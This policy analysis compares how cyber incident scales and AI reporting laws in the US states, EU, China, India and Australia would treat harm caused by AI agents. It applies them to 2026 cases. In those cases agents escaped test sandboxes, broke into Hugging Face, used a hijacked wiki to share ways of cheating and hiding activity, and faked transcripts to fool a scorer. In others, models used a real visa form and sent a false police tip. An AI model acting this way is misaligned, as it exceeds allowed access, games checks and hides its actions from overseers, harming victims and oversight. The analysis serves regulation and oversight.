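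In the same answers, CERT-In expects that if an incident affects several parties, whichever of them notices it will report it, and contracts can't remove that duty. An AI developer in India that saw in its logs that its agent had disabled a hospital's records might therefore have to report this even if the hospital hadn't noticed. The developer could argue that the incident didn't "affect" it, but China's Measures and the EU directive put the duty much more firmly on the organisation whose service suffered.

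The directions also require organisations to keep their computer system logs for 180 days. Investigators would need such logs to establish what an AI agent did, although ordinary system logs may not record the instructions and intermediate steps that led to its actions.

### The hospital under each scale

The table assumes that the hospital notices the outage at 06:20 and immediately recognises it as an incident. China is included for comparison.

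| Jurisdiction | Likely level | Who must report | First deadline | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Level 2, possibly 3 | Nobody, unless a federal civilian agency runs the hospital; the hospital once CIRCIA's rule takes effect, if the final text matches the proposal | 1 hour for the agency; 72 hours under CIRCIA | Level: likely harm to public health. CIRCIA: disruption of services |
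| EU | Significant | Hospital | 24 hours | Severe operational disruption |
| UK | Category 3, if the NCSC treats it as an attack | NHS trust | 72 hours | Level: serious impact on a large organisation. Duty: significant impact on an essential service |
| Australia | Between C1 and C3 | The body responsible for the hospital | 12 hours | Intensive care unit; material disruption of essential services |
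| India | No levels | Hospital, and possibly the developer | 6 hours | Match with a listed type of incident |
| China | Major, if the system is critical information infrastructure | Hospital | 1 hour | Loss of main functions for at least 3 hours |

Only the deadlines for China, India and American federal agencies fall before the hospital restores its records. If the report identified the agent, the authority that received it could send a warning that same morning to other hospitals with the same agent.

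The Chinese grade depends on whether the system has been officially designated. If it hasn't, the outage would probably be graded "general", and the hospital would have to report it only if at least 100,000 people were affected or another threshold applied. A severity grade can therefore depend more on an official designation or the presence of intensive care beds than on what the agent did.

### Counting effects and weighing intent

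Governments have good reasons to consider more than effects when they rate an incident. If a foreign spy has entered a power company's network but done no damage yet, a scale that counted only outages and losses would rank the intrusion near the bottom. The American scoring system can raise the grade based on the intruder's presence and identity. Identity helps officials predict what will happen next, since a state's hackers may be preparing for sabotage while a petty thief probably isn't.

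Part of this approach works for AI agents, because an intruder's presence in a sensitive network is observable and is dangerous whether or not the intruder has a motive. An analyst who finds an agent inside a grid operator's control network can record its presence without attributing a motive to it.

The actor type is much less useful. The nearest familiar label could even mislead investigators, because an AI agent that uses advanced techniques may look like a well-funded state group. PPD-41 puts the FBI in charge of investigations partly because significant incidents often have at least a possible link to a nation-state. If investigators start by assuming a state is involved, they may look for a foreign government when the best evidence is in an AI developer's logs.

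None of the American system's eight inputs directly covers whether an agent is still running, what permissions it has or how many other organisations use the same model. CISA could add these facts as answers under actor characterization without changing the formula, but it would have few past cases on which to base their values.

Intent causes more trouble when it determines whether an incident counts than when it only affects the score. In the American system, a wrong guess about the actor raises or lowers the score, and analysts can correct it later. Under Britain's wording, an incident judged not to be an attack receives no grade. Under the EU's rules for cloud providers, if the company decides there was no malice, the authorities may never receive a report, so nobody outside the company can correct that decision.

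## Do AI laws catch what cybersecurity rules leave out?

AI laws cover some of the harms that cybersecurity rules leave out. They require the model's developer to report incidents, and they count deaths and injuries even if every computer network keeps working. But the American laws set the threshold for harm so high that they would miss most of the AI incidents discussed so far. The EU's definition is wider, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers a break-in that hurts nobody.

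Most of these laws are new. In July 2025, only China and the EU required anyone to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), though China's guide for AI services isn't binding. California passed its law that September, New York followed in December, and Illinois in July 2026. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agent has escaped and broken into other systems.

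### California's critical safety incidents

*California SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The threshold measures computing power, so a very capable model that took less to train falls below it. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving such models.

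A frontier developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

| What happened | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accessed, changed or copied the model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A "catastrophic risk" became real | Presumably more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
| The developer or user lost control of the model | Death or bodily injury |
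| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Under this definition, if a thief copied the weights of one of the world's most capable models, the developer would have no incident to report until someone was hurt.

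Under the law, a risk is "catastrophic" only if it comes from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. The law excludes risks from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

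The cyber scales are hard to apply to attacks that nobody ordered. California's test partly solves this problem by comparing the AI's conduct with a human's, so it doesn't need a human offender. But murder and theft normally require intent, so someone applying the test would still have to judge the model's intent.

"Loss of control" could turn out to be the broadest of the four, since a single injury is enough and the law doesn't define the term. Suppose a patient had died in the earlier hospital outage because doctors couldn't see an allergy warning. A lawyer could argue that the hospital had lost control because the agent did something nobody wanted, or that it hadn't because staff could have switched the agent off at any moment.

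Only the deception category covers near misses, and it has an exception for evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour. A developer may have to report a model that disables its monitoring during ordinary coding work, but not one that does so in a test built to see whether it will. An agent that leaves its test environment through a badly configured firewall hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, so its escape may not be covered.

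The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but no severity grade.

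A developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, but only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but this law sets no penalty if they don't.

SB 53's whistleblower section defines a critical safety incident more widely. It includes theft of model weights that leads only to property damage, and it isn't limited to models above the computing threshold. The wider definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't change what their employer must report.

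### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, both take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover the same four kinds of incident as California's law, in almost the same words, and use the same computing threshold. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines and penalties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
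|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| The period starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so | Has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
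| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

When the reporting period starts could matter as much as how many hours it lasts. A developer in New York or Illinois can't wait until it finishes an internal investigation if it already has good reason to believe an incident occurred. In California, it could more easily argue that it had not yet "discovered" the incident.

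The first version of New York's law would have covered much more. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says the original would have required developers to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, even if it had not yet done so. Examples included unauthorised access to a model's weights and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The amendment replaced this definition of a reportable event with California's.

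New York may still be able to expand its reporting requirements, because the new office can consider adding some if they would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples include information after a critical safety incident, so it is unclear whether the office could also require reports of near misses.

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. Starting in 2028, the audits will check, among other things, whether a large developer follows its own published procedures for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. An auditor could therefore notice that a company has no reliable way of detecting these incidents.

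### What the EU calls a serious incident

The EU AI Act has a broader definition. As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
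- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to make an incident serious, even if the AI system did nothing resembling a crime. The word "indirectly" also matters because an AI system often does harm through a person who relies on it. The European Commission accepts an indirect causal link in its draft guidance on high-risk systems, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

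The Act uses this definition for two duties. One, in Article 73, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one purpose of these reports. An EU cyber law already requires financial firms to report major IT incidents. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that these firms would have to file an additional report under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights.

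Article 55 matters more for frontier models because it applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These providers must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds, so it could include a very capable model trained with less computing power.

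The Act doesn't set a number of days for these reports, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. The code, which dates from July 2025, is voluntary, but a provider that hasn't signed it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Zhang and colleagues give the code's deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, with a graduated scale for other harms. Under the code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

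These deadlines are longer than is usual in cybersecurity law. If an AI agent took down a European power company's control systems, the company would have 24 hours to send an early warning under NIS 2, while the model's provider would have two days under the code.

### Does a break-in count if nobody gets hurt?

The code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's list of harms doesn't include them. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a software company's servers, reads some source code and leaves. Nobody is injured, no infrastructure fails and the files are intact. It isn't clear that the agent's developer would have to report this as a serious incident.

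In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fischer and Presta write that the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover this because the intrusion led to none of the listed harms. They add that the Commission's guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the intrusion was reportable but that future ones may not be.

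A developer that didn't want to report could point out that the Act's list of harms is closed. The legislators included disruption of critical infrastructure and could have added break-ins, but didn't. Neither the Commission's guidelines nor a voluntary code can add a harm to a statute.

The Commission could reply that many break-ins fit the existing list. If the agent copied customer records, it may have infringed data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. If it destroyed files, it might have caused serious harm to property, if data count as property. The code's five-day deadline would also have little purpose if a breach never counted as a serious incident.

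The developer seems to have the better argument when the agent reads only non-personal files and changes nothing, but it would still be taking a risk by not reporting. The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it will enforce the Act according to them in the meantime. A company that has signed the code has even more reason to report within five days, because it relies on the code to show that it complies with the Act.

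### How the AI laws differ from the cyber rules

| | Cybersecurity rules | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Usually the operator of the affected network or service | The developer of a model above 10^26 operations | The provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Must harm have occurred? | Yes in China. Under NIS 2, data or services must be compromised, but serious consequences need only be possible | Yes, except for some cases of deception | Yes, unless a cybersecurity breach counts by itself |
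| Do training and internal tests count? | Only if they affect a network or service that the rules cover | Internal use counts; an unfinished training run may not | Unclear for models not yet on the market |
| Does harm outside networks count? | Only if a network, system or data was also affected | Yes: deaths, injuries and property damage | Yes: health, property, fundamental rights and the environment |

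The AI laws put the duty to report on the developer, which often has the best logs. But the state laws don't require the developer to tell the victim, only the authorities, so a hospital could learn about its own incident weeks after California's authorities did. The state laws also place no duty on a company that merely uses an agent, even if its staff gave the agent far too many permissions.

The rules on testing are harder to interpret. The state reporting forms include a question about internal use, so legislators clearly expected some incidents to happen before a model's release. But a "frontier model" is one that "was trained" using more than 10^26 operations, so a model halfway through training may not qualify yet, even though its developer already has a duty to report.

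The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer could argue that an agent running on an unreleased model is outside the Act, whatever the agent does. That argument would be much weaker if the test used a model that customers could already buy. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, treats training, evaluation and internal use as gaps in both the state and the EU rules.

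The table shows how these differences affect the five hypothetical cases from the discussion of China's Measures, assuming that the model is above the relevant threshold and its developer knows what happened.

| Hypothetical case | China's Measures | US state laws | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent cuts off electricity to 12 million people for a few hours; nobody is hurt | Particularly major | Probably not reportable | Unclear, because the disruption must be "irreversible" |
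| An agent leaks the personal records of 300,000 people | Not reportable | Not reportable | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights |
| A chatbot's medical advice leads to 40 deaths | Not an incident | Not reportable | Reportable |
| A model helps someone make a pathogen that infects 20,000 people | Not an incident | Reportable if more than 50 people die or become seriously ill | Reportable |
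| An agent leaves its test environment for nine hours and does no damage | Not an incident | Only if it deceived its developer and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not reportable |

The EU Act covers both the chatbot and pathogen cases, which China's Measures leave out. The state laws cover only the pathogen case. The chatbot case harms too few people to meet their threshold of more than 50, but they probably wouldn't cover it even with a higher death toll, because bad medical advice isn't among the kinds of conduct they list. The developer would have to report the deaths only if the bad advice could be described as a loss of control.

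By contrast, the blackout belongs in China's top tier, but the AI laws may not cover it. Under the state laws, the developer could argue that the agent made a mistake, that nobody was hurt and that lost business isn't property damage. Under the EU Act, it could argue that the disruption was reversible because engineers restored the power the same evening.

Cyber rules may also cover the theft of model weights better than AI laws do. The EU's cyber rules for cloud providers treat the actual or possible theft of trade secrets as a significant incident, so a developer that offers its models as a cloud service in the EU would probably have to report stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt.

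### Harm that both sets of rules miss

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case for the reporting rules because the developer has no logs of what users do.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't end the developer's duty to report incidents, though the developer can report only those it hears about. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain transparency requirements, but not models with systemic risk, and the state laws have no exception for open weights.

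A company that modifies the model may also have no duty to report, even though it may be the party most responsible for making the model dangerous. Under SB 53, it becomes a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations itself. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model below both computing thresholds and follows its instructions to make a poison that kills ten people. No network has been harmed, so the cyber rules don't apply. The model's developer has no duty under the state laws, and none under Article 55 unless the Commission has designated the model. The police will investigate the deaths, but nobody has to tell an AI or cybersecurity regulator that a model was involved.

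Both sets of rules can also fail to cover harm spread across many victims. If a faulty agent costs 200,000 small firms $10,000 each, the total is $2 billion, but each firm's loss is probably too small for most cyber rules to cover. The state laws count damage from "a single incident", and the developer could argue that there were 200,000 separate incidents.

### Is the American threshold too high?

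Fischer and Presta consider California's definition narrow and find that no AI agent's escape has clearly met it so far. According to GovAI, California officials said even the Hugging Face intrusion was below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

California legislators kept SB 53 narrow on purpose. An analysis for the State Assembly describes it as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill the governor vetoed in 2024. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with transparency and collecting evidence for future regulation without holding back a valuable technology.

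A high threshold also keeps the number of reports manageable. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour by AI companies' products. If developers had to report 20,000 of them a year, a state office would receive about 80 every working day. Most would probably be trivial, and staff could easily overlook the few that mattered. The OSCE warns of the same problem when cyber thresholds are too low.

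The third argument is that a high threshold makes the duty clearer. A company can usually establish whether somebody has died or been injured. It would find it much harder to decide, as New York's original law required, whether an agent's odd behaviour "suggests" that the model could cause critical harm. DLA Piper reports that many terms in the EU's broader definition are vague or undefined, and that companies have criticised them for making it hard to plan their reporting.

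The argument about the number of reports is convincing for everyday misbehaviour, such as an agent editing a file it was told to leave alone. It is much weaker for stolen weights or a break-in at another company. These are surely rarer, and a developer that discovers one will have little doubt that it is serious. California could add both to its list without overwhelming the Office of Emergency Services with reports.

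California's definition contains vague terms, which weakens the argument about clarity. Developers still have to decide what "loss of control" means and when deception shows a "materially increased" risk. The state also can't collect much evidence from incidents that nobody has to report. According to SB 53's findings, reporting should inform the government of "ongoing and emerging risks", but for most incidents, developers don't have to report until someone has been hurt.

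SB 53 requires a yearly review, starting by 1 January 2027, in which California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. The review doesn't have to consider the definition of a critical safety incident.

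## How were the 2026 intrusions by AI agents treated under the rules?

No regulator appears to have graded the severity of any of the intrusions by AI agents that came to light in 2026. California officials found that the best documented one fell below the state's reporting threshold. The European Commission received reports on at least two and had not announced a finding by early December.

According to GovAI, the public learned about these events from outside researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents had broken into, and government evaluators, rather than through mandatory reporting.

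### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned some safeguards off, and the agents weren't supposed to have internet access. They reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to one group of its machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform, and copied some private data. One agent altered a private code repository, but the change never reached the software that customers use.

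An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the rest, but the tested version had fewer safeguards than the commercial version.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. METR found that some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

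The known harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models or datasets, and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It rebuilt the compromised machines, brought in forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were.

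OpenAI had seen several warning signs by then:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. The staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- **5 July:** Staff found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software service, and shut it down. Cyber tests resumed two days later.
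- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A new alert led staff to investigate the agents' activity.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. It told the public the next day.

For at least four days, Hugging Face knew about the harm but not its source, while OpenAI had evidence of the source in its own logs.

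An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

There is much better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI's response. METR's researchers had more than 1,000 transcripts, but their agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive to object to the company's reported restrictions on independent auditing. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

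### The German wiki

DseWiki is a small German site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Starting in May 2026, OpenAI's agents made at least 15,000 edits. They used the site to exchange ways of cheating on tasks, getting around restrictions and hiding what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups.

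Seetharaman and Satter first reported the incident for Reuters on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, drawing on work by independent researchers who had searched the internet for unauthorised agents. The known harm was a flooded website and a lot of work for its moderator. The site was unavailable in September, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026), but that doesn't prove the agents took it down.

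It is unclear when OpenAI found out. Reuters' sources said officials had known for weeks before the story appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations with links to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI may have known well before it dealt with the Hugging Face intrusion, but the visits are only circumstantial evidence.

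OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it "misalignment", the industry's term for a model acting against its developer's intentions. PYMNTS reports that the company promised to publish a framework for disclosing such behaviour and said the industry had no established standard for this. Volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds are small, and outsiders have not confirmed many of them.

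Whether this was a cyber incident depends on what the agents did besides posting. The public can edit a wiki, so the posts alone are hardly unauthorised access. But the researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that these amounted to a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed.

In an article carried by Xinhua, *“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛”，竟然是AI干的！* (2026), China's Ministry of State Security accused the company of 瞒报, concealing something it should have reported, and argued that the silence had allowed a similar incident on another foreign platform within months. The second claim is hard to prove. OpenAI says the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face intrusion, though a public warning in June might have made other platforms more alert.

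The ministry did not assign the incident a severity tier. China's rules probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report it, because the harmed network belonged to someone else.

### Medicare, Gemini and the visa forms

An OpenAI agent also breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before it finished its internal investigation.

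Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. When an outside lab runs the tests, it may learn of an incident before the developer does. Neither the state AI laws nor Article 55 of the EU AI Act seems to require a testing lab to report what a developer's model does in its tests, so an official report would depend on the lab telling the developer.

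In Anthropic's case, one of the company's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

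Hoefer describes another Anthropic incident that no cyber scale would capture. In July, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police, who heard about it in early October, criticised the delay. The tip damaged no network or data, but false information can send officers after an innocent person.

### California's threshold

On 10 August, a California legislative committee held a hearing on the Hugging Face case. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said the law isn't meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

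Nobody died or was injured, so the main question is whether the case fits SB 53's category for models that deceive their developer.

The law's exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED describes the exception more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. METR found that agents had extensively researched how to fake or delete parts of their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked passages, all of them small.

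A lawyer could therefore argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way the test wasn't built to provoke. The state would then have to decide whether this showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which would make the question hard to dismiss. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and they faked things only on a small scale. The officials' conclusion is reasonable, but the law's wording leaves more room for doubt than Snow's short answer suggests.

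After the finding, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation. At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

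Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the wiki case either, or the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed after OpenAI disclosed its own. The later cases haven't clearly met the law's definition.

### The European Commission's inquiries

OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face intrusion. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, judged the disclosure insufficient and began looking into the case, according to Fischer and Presta.

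OpenAI also filed a report about the wiki. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed this in September but wouldn't say when the Commission received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the agents had been active since May. Regnier also stressed that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

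The Commission didn't name the legal basis for the report either. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, compares the wiki case with the Act's definition of a serious incident and finds no obvious match. Nobody was hurt, critical infrastructure kept running, and the agents filled a dormant website, which falls far short of serious harm to property. He suggests OpenAI had a reason to report anyway, since it had just said publicly that disclosure needed to improve.

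Hennis points out that the EU's code of practice deals with near misses too. Companies that have signed it must reassess their safety frameworks if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable, but they don't have to report near misses to the Commission. The code lists monitoring public forums as one way to follow what a model does after its release. A company that monitored wikis this way might have found the agents' posts before outsiders did.

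By October, the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about how they test and contain their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied to this kind of testing, because it exempts some research.

The Act may not cover the internal research model at Hugging Face, because it was never on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, and agents running on it executed code on one of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI could argue that the tested version had fewer safeguards and so was not the one it sold. However, if a developer could avoid the Act by turning off a released model's safeguards, the exemption would cover some of the most dangerous tests.

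The companies might also argue in their defence that the Commission can't punish them for the events at Hugging Face and on the wiki in May and July, because it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. This defence would help them less if the Commission objected to their later answers, because it can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information.

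On 6 December, the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The Commission had not opened formal proceedings or found that either company broke the Act, although some accounts already describe the October questions as an investigation.

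### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

The Trump administration responded to Anthropic's incidents on 9 October by announcing that AI companies must report security incidents to the government immediately and remedy the harm to anyone affected, according to Yicai's *特朗普政府要求AI公司在发生安全事件后立即上报* (2026). Anthropic had told the government about the unauthorised use of its systems in late September. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is to oversee the new requirement.

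Yicai calls the requirement mandatory, but its legal force is doubtful because no federal law clearly requires such reports. The government buys AI services and can restrict exports, so it can still pressure a company that ignores the demand.

The demand, as Hoefer and Yicai describe it, sets no minimum level of harm, so all the events in this section would probably qualify, including the visa applications. There was no procedure for following the demand when it was made. A few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design one for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. Until it exists, companies have to decide for themselves what counts as an incident and what "immediately" means.

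### The events under four sets of rules

The table compares the five main events with the rules from earlier sections. An asterisk marks an inference from a rule's wording and the known facts. The China column shows whether the same event at a similar organisation in China would have reached "relatively large", the lowest tier that operators must report.

| Event | China's lowest reportable tier | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | Cyber rules where the victim is |
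|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Possibly, through financial loss or the catch-all clause* | Below the threshold, according to state officials | OpenAI notified the EU; lawyers disagree about whether it had to | US: no general federal duty yet. EU: possibly, if Hugging Face counts as a cloud provider there* |
| German wiki | No* | Not covered | OpenAI filed a report; legal basis not public | Germany: probably no duty for a small community site* |
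| Medicare statistics portal | Probably not, unless important data leaked* | Not clearly met | Depends on whether a breach counts by itself* | Australia: a duty only if the portal is part of a critical asset, which seems unlikely* |
| Gemini and three companies | Depends on each company's data and losses* | Not clearly met | Depends on whether a breach counts by itself* | Depends on each company's country and sector* |
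| US visa forms | No* | Not clearly met | Probably not reportable* | US: within an hour, if the State Department's security team identifies an incident* |

The Hugging Face intrusion comes closest to China's threshold for financial loss, 5 million yuan (about US$700,000). The company hasn't published its losses, but they could be large if the cost of investigating counts as a direct loss. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits just to study the agents' behaviour.

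An official could also use the catch-all clause, which covers a "relatively serious" threat as well as actual harm. The agents had credentials for many of Hugging Face's systems and altered one of its private code repositories. If a harmful change had reached the software that customers use, the damage could have spread to many other organisations.

The same intrusion could also be significant under the EU's rules for cloud providers if the access was "suspectedly malicious". On 16 July, Hugging Face believed it was dealing with an attacker, so it would have had good reason to suspect malice. Five days later, it knew that the agents had been trying to cheat on a test, which makes "malicious" much harder to apply to the same access.

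The visa case probably did the least damage, but it may fall under the strictest deadline in the table, which gives US federal agencies one hour. Submitting false applications through an official form could count as an incident because it may violate an acceptable use policy. The State Department might disagree, since it considers its systems uncompromised.

In the Medicare case, even if Australia's reporting deadlines for critical assets had applied to the portal, a month of silence from OpenAI wouldn't have broken them. The reporting period might have started only when somebody opened the email, unless the portal's staff had already noticed the breach.

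### Little measured harm and no human attacker

The intrusions scored low partly because they did little of the damage the scales measure. As far as is known, the agents caused no long outage of an essential service, and Fischer and Presta report that most of the attacks exposed no personal data.

The low scores are appropriate for the harm that occurred but much less useful for judging the danger. At Hugging Face, the agents had enough access to do serious damage, and the harm was limited largely because they were looking for information about a test. An agent with the same access and a task that involved deleting files could have caused an incident several levels higher. The two incidents would get very different grades on a scale based on harm, even though the failure to contain the agents was the same.

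Nobody has measured all the harm either. Hugging Face has published no estimate of its costs, and nobody seems to have counted the hours the wiki's moderator spent deleting pages. Small victims are especially likely to go uncounted, because they have no security team and no duty to report.

The scales also depend on someone noticing that separate events are related. OpenAI's warning signs in May, June and early July looked like internal problems, and each would probably have been too minor to count under any of the four sets of rules. Together they showed that agents were repeatedly getting around their restrictions, communicating with one another and reaching the internet. That pattern predicted what happened next better than the damage from any one event did.

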